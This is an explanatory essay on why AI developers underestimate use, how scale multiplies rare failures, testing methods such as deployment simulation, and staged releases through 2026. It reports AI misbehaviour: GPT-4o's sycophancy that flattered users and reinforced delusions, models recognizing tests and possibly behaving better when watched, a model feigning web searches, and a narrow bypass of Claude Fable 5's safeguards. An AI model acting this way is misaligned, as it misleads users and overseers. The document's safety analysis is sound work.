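Forecasts for unlimited plans can also be too low because the people who buy them are often the heaviest users. That may be why ChatGPT Pro subscribers used more than OpenAI had expected. If a service has 100 subscribers on a basic plan, of whom 90 send 100 requests a month and ten send 2,000, the average is 290. If only the ten heavy users move to an expensive unlimited plan, the average on that plan will be 2,000, nearly seven times the 290 the company would expect from its existing customers. Once they have paid, subscribers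 also have no financial reason to limit their use. OpenAI's own employees can use as much AI as they want, and ITPro reported that some of its researchers use $7,000 worth of tokens a day.

Every group or habit that a forecaster leaves out makes the forecast lower. But forecasters can also count people who never become users, as AT&T did with the Picturephone. This explanation therefore predicts low forecasts mainly for products that turn out to have many uses, and people may not know which products those are until after the launch.

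### When having too few computers is the safer mistake

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). About three months later, he disclosed that the company had outgrown its plan.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic might be unable to meet all the demand for its models, because ordering too many computers could ruin the company. Its revenue was roughly $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year, so two more years of such growth would take it to $1 trillion. Data centers take one to two years to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order computers for that revenue long before it arrived. If it committed to spending $1 trillion a year and revenue then grew only fivefold each year, it would have $250 billion to pay the bill. If the tenfold growth came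 a year late, it would have $100 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion would not be enough to save the company.

Amodei did the multiplication correctly and said that part of him wondered whether the tenfold growth would continue, so he was not underestimating exponential growth. He still chose not to bet the company on it. He had an interest in defending this choice, since Anthropic was spending less than some competitors, whom he criticized as reckless. But he made the argument before he disclosed the shortage, so it wasn't just an excuse for the shortage.

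A simple calculation shows how far a sensible capacity plan can fall below a forecast. Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 and brings in $1.50 if customers use it. If the company has one unit too few, it misses 50 cents of profit. If it has one too many, it loses $1. It should keep adding units until the chance that the last one will stand idle is:

cost of one too few ÷ (cost of one too few + cost of one too many) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

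The company will then run short two times out of three, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If idle computers could also bankrupt it, and it counts that risk as another $1 per unit, it should buy enough to meet demand only one time in five (0.5 ÷ 2.5). For example, if its median forecast is fivefold growth and the uncertainty is lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.7, it should buy enough for only 2.8-fold growth.

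Unequal costs could explain much of Anthropic's shortage in the spring of 2026, but probably not all of it, because growth exceeded even the highest scenario in the company's plan. Such costs can justify buying fewer computers than the highest scenario requires, but not leaving a higher scenario out of the forecast, unless the company plans only for outcomes it is willing to pay for.

Unwillingness to pay for capacity explains the shortages at ChatGPT's launch less well. Turley said that OpenAI ran out of GPUs and database connections and hit its suppliers' usage limits because "nothing was really set up to run a product." Extra database connections would probably have cost little compared with a data center. OpenAI had warned users that a research preview might go down, which made a shortage less embarrassing and gave the company less reason to prepare. But Turley wondered whether the dashboard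 was broken, and he would have had no reason to if OpenAI's staff had expected heavy use and decided not to pay for more servers.

### Bias, unpredictability and choice

Familiarity and exponential growth bias are errors of judgment that can repeatedly make forecasts too low, so a company that keeps records could notice and correct them. Imitation makes uptake unpredictable, so forecasts need a wider range. New audiences and heavier use can involve both misjudgment and unpredictability. For example, a company that ignores an obvious group of customers is making an avoidable mistake, but it may have no way of knowing which of ten less obvious groups will adopt the product.

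A developer may choose to buy fewer computers than it expects to need because idle ones could bankrupt it, and a better forecast might not change that choice. A safety assessment should therefore base expected use on the forecast rather than the capacity plan.

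## How wide use turns rare failures into frequent ones

A failure too rare to appear in a trial can happen every day once a release becomes popular. The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate, so a developer that gets 1,000 times as many uses as it forecast can expect 1,000 times as many failures, even if it measured the failure rate perfectly. Developers also struggle to measure the failure rate accurately.

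### Small percentages of ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI didn't say how many people that was, but a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million.

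| Weekly users | Signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 70 |
| 1 million | 1,500 | 700 |
| 800 million | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

The first row is the largest audience that OpenAI's staff bet ChatGPT would have in its first week, and the last is roughly its audience in late 2026. Only the 800 million row matches the period in which OpenAI measured the percentages. The other rows assume the same percentages, although early users may have been quite different from later ones.

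These numbers count people in distress, not failures by ChatGPT. Many of them may have been unwell before they opened the app, and ChatGPT may have responded well. We can't calculate the number of failures because OpenAI didn't publish how often ChatGPT responded badly in ordinary conversations. It did report that its new model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be well below 9%.

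Suppose ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, or 12,000 people. OpenAI estimated that its updates reduced bad responses in such conversations by 65%, which would lower that number to 4,200. A 2.9-fold increase in users would then bring it back to about 12,000. ChatGPT grew by nearly that much, from 300 million weekly users to 800 million, in the ten months before OpenAI published its estimates.

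The percentages are uncertain. When something is very rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its results considerably. The percentages also depend on whether they count users or messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, compared with 0.07% of users, partly because someone in distress may also send many messages about other things.

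### What a clean test can miss

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 requests and finds no failures. The model may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent tests will all go well is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean result, the developer can look for the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

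e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln(20) ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes every one of n tests, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to 100 failures, the developer would need 3 million tests without a failure.

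A trial with a few dozen people provides much less evidence. Suppose each of the 50 or so friends and family members who tried the ChatGPT prototype had a 0.15% chance of showing signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which was the rate among users in 2025. The chance of seeing even one such person that week would have been only 7%. OpenAI could easily have concluded that people didn't talk to chatbots about suicide.

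Developers can learn more from each test by choosing requests that are likely to cause failures. If a failure is 1,000 times as common among those requests, passing 10,000 of these tests is as informative about it as passing 10 million ordinary ones. This works only for failures the testers have thought of, and it doesn't show how often those failures will happen in ordinary use.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the testers recognize every failure, and that the model behaves the same in tests as with customers. If any of these assumptions is wrong, there may be more than 30,000 failures.

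### Forecasting the worst requests from a small test

An ordinary test records only whether each reply was bad. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, got more information from the same requests by estimating the probability of a bad reply to each one. If that probability is one in a million for one request and one in a thousand for another, trying each once will probably find nothing wrong with either, but the second is much more worrying.

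The method then focuses on the requests with the highest probabilities, because they often account for most of the risk. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest probability is a rough estimate of the worst a developer should expect among 1,000 requests. The tenth highest, at the edge of the top 1%, is a rough estimate of the worst among 100. Comparing the two shows how quickly the worst case gets worse as the number of requests grows.

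Jones and colleagues found that this growth usually follows a regular pattern, which extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect. If Q(n) is the probability of a bad reply to the worst of n requests, the pattern is:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimated the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test, which let them calculate Q for a much larger number of requests.

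For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a bad reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third each time, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | Chance of a bad reply to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
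| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

In this example, a developer who tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures. But if a million people each sent a request, there would probably be at least one request that gets a bad reply fairly often.

To test the method, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each one. They used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst case in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

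A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 60 would count as accurate if the truth were one in six. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by factors in the thousands. Still, the method did better than fitting a bell curve to the results for all the requests, which had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low less often (34% of the time, compared with 72%), which matters because a forecast that is too low could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

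Risk can also come from many requests that are each almost harmless. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, and found that it could be high even when no single request was likely to get a bad reply.

Their forecasts were more accurate in a test without attackers. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether to avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when carrying out a real task.

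The developer has to estimate how many requests people will send, because the method can't predict that number. Any error in the estimate carries over into the forecast of risk. In the example above, a developer that expected 10,000 requests would forecast a worst case of one in 460. If it received a million, the worst case would be one in 15, about 30 times as high, even though the method had worked perfectly.

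Popular models also receive far more requests than the researchers could test. The researchers extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, while going from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion would require a factor of a million. They drew the small and large samples from the same source, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and ordinary customers find new uses for a model.

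### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer that already has a popular chatbot can test a new model on what its customers actually write. OpenAI's researchers described such a method, called deployment simulation, in July 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, carried it out in five steps:

1. They took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeping everything up to each message and deleting what came after it.
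2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated system searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of bad behavior.
4. Another model checked the replies for 20 known kinds of failure. The share of replies with each one became the predicted failure rate.
5. After the release, they applied the same checks to real conversations and compared the results with the predictions.

One advantage of replaying real conversations is that the model is less likely to recognize the test. When the researchers showed records of conventional tests to GPT-5.2, it classified at least 98.9% of them as tests in every group. It classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. If models behave better when they recognize a test, conventional tests will make them look safer than they are.

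The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared predicted and actual rates for 20 kinds of failure in three of the releases, and the resulting 60 pairs had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is strong, but some kinds of failure are always much more common than others, and any method that captured this difference would get a fairly high correlation. For example, ChatGPT invents facts far more often than it praises extremists.

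Predicting how failure rates will change from one model to the next is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on nine kinds of forbidden content. The usual tests reuse difficult requests that earlier models handled badly. In 13 cases, the actual failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the usual tests in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

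The researchers also tried assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but not on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of those. A developer would care most about these larger changes, but it can't know before the release which kinds of failure will have them.

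The study gives failure rates per 100,000 replies. The table converts five predictions for GPT-5.4, including the worst and the best, into failures per 100 million replies.

| Kind of failure | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1,700 | 35,200 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10,600 | 32,100 |
| Supporting extremism | 1,300 | 4,600 |
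| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3,100 | 5,200 |
| Helping with violent crime | 15,900 | 15,900 |

OpenAI's worst prediction was 1.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Over 100 million conversations, that would mean 33,500 more failures than predicted if each conversation had one reply, or 167,500 more if each had five. This kind of failure is fairly harmless, but the prediction for emotional dependence was also too low, by a factor of three.

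An error in the estimated failure rate multiplies any error in the forecast of use. If the estimated rate is 21 times too low and the forecast is ten times too low, the developer will expect about one failure for every 200 that happen.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools responded. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying people's conversations with GPT-5.4 through the same model, which should have reproduced the real failure rates but didn't. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the method much more accurate. The researchers improved the simulation once after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results they were trying to predict.

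Simulations will still miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it, while 100 million real conversations will contain about ten cases. Large studies of real use can miss rare failures too. After GPT-5.4's release, researchers searched about 700,000 conversations and found no new kind of bad behavior. But they assumed they would reliably notice a kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten unknown kinds. They could therefore rule out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, a failure would occur about 2,900 times in 100 million conversations.

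Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the previous model didn't have. Before November 2022, OpenAI had no ChatGPT conversations to replay. Even in 2026, the study's forecasts for ChatGPT left out conversations with attached files and all traffic from the API, business accounts and Codex. A separate experiment replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions, but they all came from OpenAI employees.

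Using older chats may make less difference than expected. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But WildChat contains ordinary chats, which can't show what will happen when people give an agent access to their email or have it run a program overnight.

### Safety staff prepared for a small launch

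Wide use can make individual failures more harmful even if the failure rate stays the same. Staff who notice a problem quickly may be able to block an abusive account or change the model before it affects many people. If a release attracts far more users than expected, each employee has more problems to deal with, and some will last longer.

OpenAI's safety staff had little chance to prepare for ChatGPT. According to the Atlantic article that Willison quotes, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. Intelligibberish (2026), a website's summary of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, says the trust and safety team had barely a dozen people when ChatGPT became popular. That number is secondhand, but it fits OpenAI's expectation of at most 100,000 users in the first week. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that people soon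 used the chatbot in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and that this deepened a split between employees who wanted to launch more products and those who wanted to slow down.

Automated detectors can check every message, but people still have to review what they flag. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of a crisis, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. At a million messages a day, it will flag about 90 real cases and 1,000 false alarms. A dozen people who each review 200 messages a day can handle all of them. At 100 million messages a day, the detector will flag about 109,000, and the same team can review only about 2% of them. Most people in crisis will then get no help from the staff, even though the detector is just as accurate.

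The company could hire more reviewers, but finding and training them takes time. OpenAI grew quickly after 2022 and still seems to have had too few. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones.

A larger team doesn't help if nobody has told it what to look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. So the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

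Useful warnings can also fail to reach the people who could act on them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the case of a user named Brooks, whose false beliefs ChatGPT had encouraged. Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had detectors that could flag when the chatbot was agreeing with Brooks too much, but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety work. Brooks also wrote to customer support several times. Adler said the staff sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalization settings, and didn't pass the case to the safety team.

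### Uses that the tests did not cover

If people start using a model for something its developer didn't test, the failure rate can rise without any change to the model. Suppose a chatbot fails in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations but in one in 100 conversations about personal crises. If crises make up 1% of 100 million conversations, there will be about 20,000 failures. If their share rises to 10%, there will be about 109,000. A developer that predicted the number of conversations correctly but assumed that crises still made up 1% would expect less than a fifth of the failures that occurred.

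OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests didn't prevent the release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favorable results and released the update.

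A larger trial of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. The rule of three assumes that someone recognizes each failure, but many users gave flattering replies a thumbs-up. Ten times as many testers would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much people liked the flattery. The company had also started using those ratings to train the model, so it was partly rewarding the behavior it should have been trying to prevent.

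OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, and users immediately complained that the chatbot was praising obviously bad ideas. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Wide use can reveal a failure much faster than a small trial, but by then a huge number of people have been exposed to it.

Withdrawing the update didn't solve the whole problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Altman also described as too sycophantic, and kept it as the default until August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to the hospital and three who died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some people might have become ill anyway and the reporters would have missed many other cases.

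OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. That use had not been a main focus of its safety work. OpenAI had misjudged what people would use ChatGPT for, and correctly forecasting the number of users would not have fixed that.

OpenAI may not have known how many people would turn to ChatGPT for advice, but it had some warning of what could go wrong. In 2020, its staff learned that people were becoming attached to chatbot companions in Replika, an app that ran on one of the company's models. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave detailed, disturbing guidance. She told The New York Times that some of the later harm to users "was not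 only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one before the update.

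## Staged release as a limit on use and a way to measure it

A developer that can't predict how many people will use a release can stage it to limit the number. The limit keeps failures few while the failure rate is still uncertain, and early users give the developer data on uptake and misuse that it couldn't get from its own staff.

### How large each step should be

Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, and its developer runs a trial of 100,000 uses. The chance that the trial includes at least one failure is:

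1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

About nine out of ten such trials will find nothing wrong. If the developer then releases the model to everyone and people use it 100 million times a week, it will fail about 100 times a week.

A trial of 100,000 uses with no failures provides almost no evidence about whether a model fails once in a million uses or never. A developer that considered those two rates equally likely before the trial should still give the higher one a 47.5% chance afterwards. But the trial is strong evidence against more common failures. If the model failed once in 10,000 uses, a trial of this size would produce about ten failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000.

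If the developer adds larger steps, it can catch the rarer failure before most of the harm happens:

| Step | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 uses | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million uses | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million uses | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A developer that recognizes every failure will almost certainly find this one by the end of the third step, after about 11 failures in total.

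How large a release step can safely be depends on the size of the one before. By the rule of three, a model that gets through n uses without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n. If the next step is ten times as large, it could therefore produce about 30 failures on average, whether n is a thousand or a million. If the next step is only twice as large, the average could be about six, and if it is 100 times as large, about 300.

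Smaller steps take longer, though. Going from 1,000 uses to a billion takes six tenfold steps or 20 doublings. At two weeks a step, the tenfold steps take 12 weeks and the doublings take 40.

Whether 30 failures are acceptable depends on what they are. A developer may tolerate 30 wrong answers about train times, but not 30 cases of serious help with a cyberattack. If even one failure would be a disaster, the developer can't wait for it to show up in a trial. Before the first stage of the release, the developer has to look for the failure by attacking its own model, and add safeguards.

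### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The best-known early staged release was that of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest and ending with one about 12 times its size. Anyone could download each version once it was out, so the staging limited what people could do with GPT-2 but not how many could use it.

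Between release steps, OpenAI's staff monitored online forums where people had previously organized disinformation or harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no sign that anyone was building a tool to do it. Four outside research groups studied questions such as whether readers could recognize the model's text. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that real misuse would affect the timing of later steps, but did not say how many examples it would take. They also acknowledged that forums reveal little about skilled groups, such as those working for governments, so the monitoring was weakest for the people who could have done the most harm.

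OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and staged access to it, starting with a private beta. It explained that it couldn't anticipate all the consequences and that it could adjust access later (OpenAI, 2020). Its staff also reviewed each customer's application before launch, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse.

OpenAI learned from the beta about uses it had failed to predict. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) also mentions spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it feared long fake articles, but a pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules.

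The GPT-3 waitlist was much less effective as a cap on use. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that in March 2021, eight months before the waitlist ended, more than 300 applications were using the model and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. At a failure rate of one per million words, that would be 4,500 failures a day. The waitlist limited how many developers could build on GPT-3, but each of them could bring in any number of users. OpenAI (2021) said that progress with safeguards made it possible to drop the waitlist that November.

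OpenAI came closest to the textbook version of staged release with DALL·E 2, an image generator, in 2022. It began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week and hoped to go faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. Users had made 3 million images by then. OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, or fewer than about 15 per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The true rate could have been higher, because reviewers didn't see violations that the system missed.

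The preview also shows how limiting harm can get in the way of measuring it. OpenAI asked early users not to share realistic images that included faces. Jang thought this had limited harm, but it meant the company learned less about what would happen if people did share them.

In July, OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waitlist. If it had kept to 1,000 a week since May, it had added only about 9,000 people by then, so the new group was roughly 100 times as large. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists several changes the company had made because of the preview, including more accurate filters and a ban on uploading realistic faces. Each new user got enough free credits for 50 requests in the first month, so a million users could make at most 50 million free requests, although anyone could buy more. OpenAI removed the waitlist in September, when DALL·E had more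 than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). If people saved or shared every image, there would be up to 300 confirmed violations a day at the preview's rate.

Two months later, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone at once. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called this the latest step in its "iterative deployment", but the earlier steps it named were other models, such as GPT-3. It asked users to report harmful replies and offered prizes for good feedback, but mentioned no cap or expected number of users. OpenAI's staff expected so few users that they may have thought of the public launch as a small trial, but their low forecast did not limit sign-ups. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, while DALL·E 2 had taken more than three months to reach that number.

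### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic didn't offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, the company cited its "large increase in capabilities". According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic called this a "gated research preview", whereas ChatGPT's research preview was open to the public.

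This restriction was also meant to give the partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find them too. Willison (2026) found that argument convincing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Such a head start is useful even if the developer learns nothing about the failure rate.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone, saying that its new safeguards were strong enough. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. For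 most people, Anthropic now restricted certain topics rather than access to the whole model.

Before the launch, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Then the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrower way around the safeguards. On June 12, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

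The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. If so, the bypass gave attackers little new help. The company has kept the two levels of access. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September it opened Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

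OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two steps because the US government asked it to. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

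OpenAI also had its own reason for the preview, which was to learn whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. The model had not reached the level of hacking ability that the company's rules treat as critical, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to run automated attacks on the safeguards, which is a better way to look for rare failures than relying on 20 companies to encounter them.

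OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after a 13-day preview (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026). Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models during the preview. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the preview affected the release or only delayed it.

### Limits that end when the chips arrive

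Companies also limit use because they don't have enough computing power, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT images in 2025. To users, this rationing can look just like a staged release. But a company that was only rationing would lift its limits once it had enough computing power, even if its safety team had just found a new problem, while a company that was staging for safety would keep its limits until it had better evidence.

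The launch of Fable 5 included limits for both safety and capacity. For safety, only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic also expected demand for Fable 5 to be very high and "difficult to predict", so it included the model in subscriptions for just two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had enough capacity. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day.

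This arrangement protected Anthropic's servers, but it would have been a poor safety measure, because someone who wanted to misuse the model could pay for it. Rationing can still help by accident, since slower growth gives safety staff more time to notice problems. But the company may lift the limits without anyone deciding that it is safe.

The table compares what each limit applied to and why the developer said it was there.

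| Release | What the developer limited | Stated reason | What allowed wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Size of the published model | Possible misuse | Little sign of misuse; research with partners |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Developers and their applications | Consequences hard to anticipate | Progress with safeguards |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Number of users | Learning about risks and misuse | Better filters and detection |
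| ChatGPT, 2022 | No announced cap | None | Open from the start |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Organizations with access | Large increase in capabilities | New safeguards, for Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Topics | Help with hacking and biology | Still limited |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Companies with access | Government request; uncertainty about uses | Government testing and the company's own |
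| Fable 5 in subscriptions, 2026 | Use included in the price | Unpredictable demand, too few computers | More capacity |

The last row is the only case in which a developer cited uncertainty about the amount of use as a reason for a limit, and its concern was computing capacity. OpenAI cited uncertainty about how people would use GPT-3 and GPT-5.6, which is closer to a safety argument about scale. But OpenAI didn't say that either model needed more protection because a very large number of people might use it.

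### Who decides on the next step

None of these announcements gave a number at which the expansion would stop. Jang wrote that OpenAI would add people faster as it gained confidence, so the company could decide later how much confidence was enough. Solaiman and colleagues had found it hard to weigh benefits against harms before each GPT-2 release and called for better ways to make such decisions.

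A developer could write down a stopping rule in advance. If its staff can deal with 500 confirmed violations a day and the next step is capped at 5 million images a day, it should go ahead only if the violation rate is below one in 10,000. A launch that goes straight from a small trial to the whole public has no cap, so the developer has to replace the 5 million with a forecast of use. Developers find use hard to predict, and the rule is only as reliable as the forecast.

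The developer usually decides for itself whether to widen access, although it earns more if it does. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, and argued that auditors could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would cut them off.

In 2026 the US government took on part of this role. It has no product to sell, but companies disliked how it did the job. OpenAI didn't want government approval of access to become permanent, because the requirement kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. Anthropic wanted the government to follow a transparent process and apply the same rules to every leading developer.

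### Unrepresentative users, rivals and leaks

Early users can be so different from later ones that even a large trial is misleading. Suppose a failure happens only with a kind of software that one company in 1,000 uses. A preview with 20 randomly chosen companies has a 2% chance of including one that uses it, even if those companies send a hundred million requests. The developer would need about 3,000 companies to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

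In practice, developers rarely choose preview users at random. OpenAI chose people it trusted for the DALL·E 2 preview, and Anthropic chose organizations that protect software. These choices make sense for limiting harm, but such users are unlikely to try what a criminal or a lonely teenager would. A neutral board could choose a wider range of early users. A developer could also admit people at random from a waitlist, although the list would include only people keen enough to join it. It may be better to keep measuring use at every stage of the release, since each new group is a little more like the general public.

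Competition makes it hard to release a model in stages. While OpenAI was holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, students at two universities built their own copies. One student decided not to publish, but another group released a similar model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI published its largest version. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), serious research on a model's effects on society usually takes weeks or months, sometimes years. A company whose rivals release a new model every few months can't easily wait that long.

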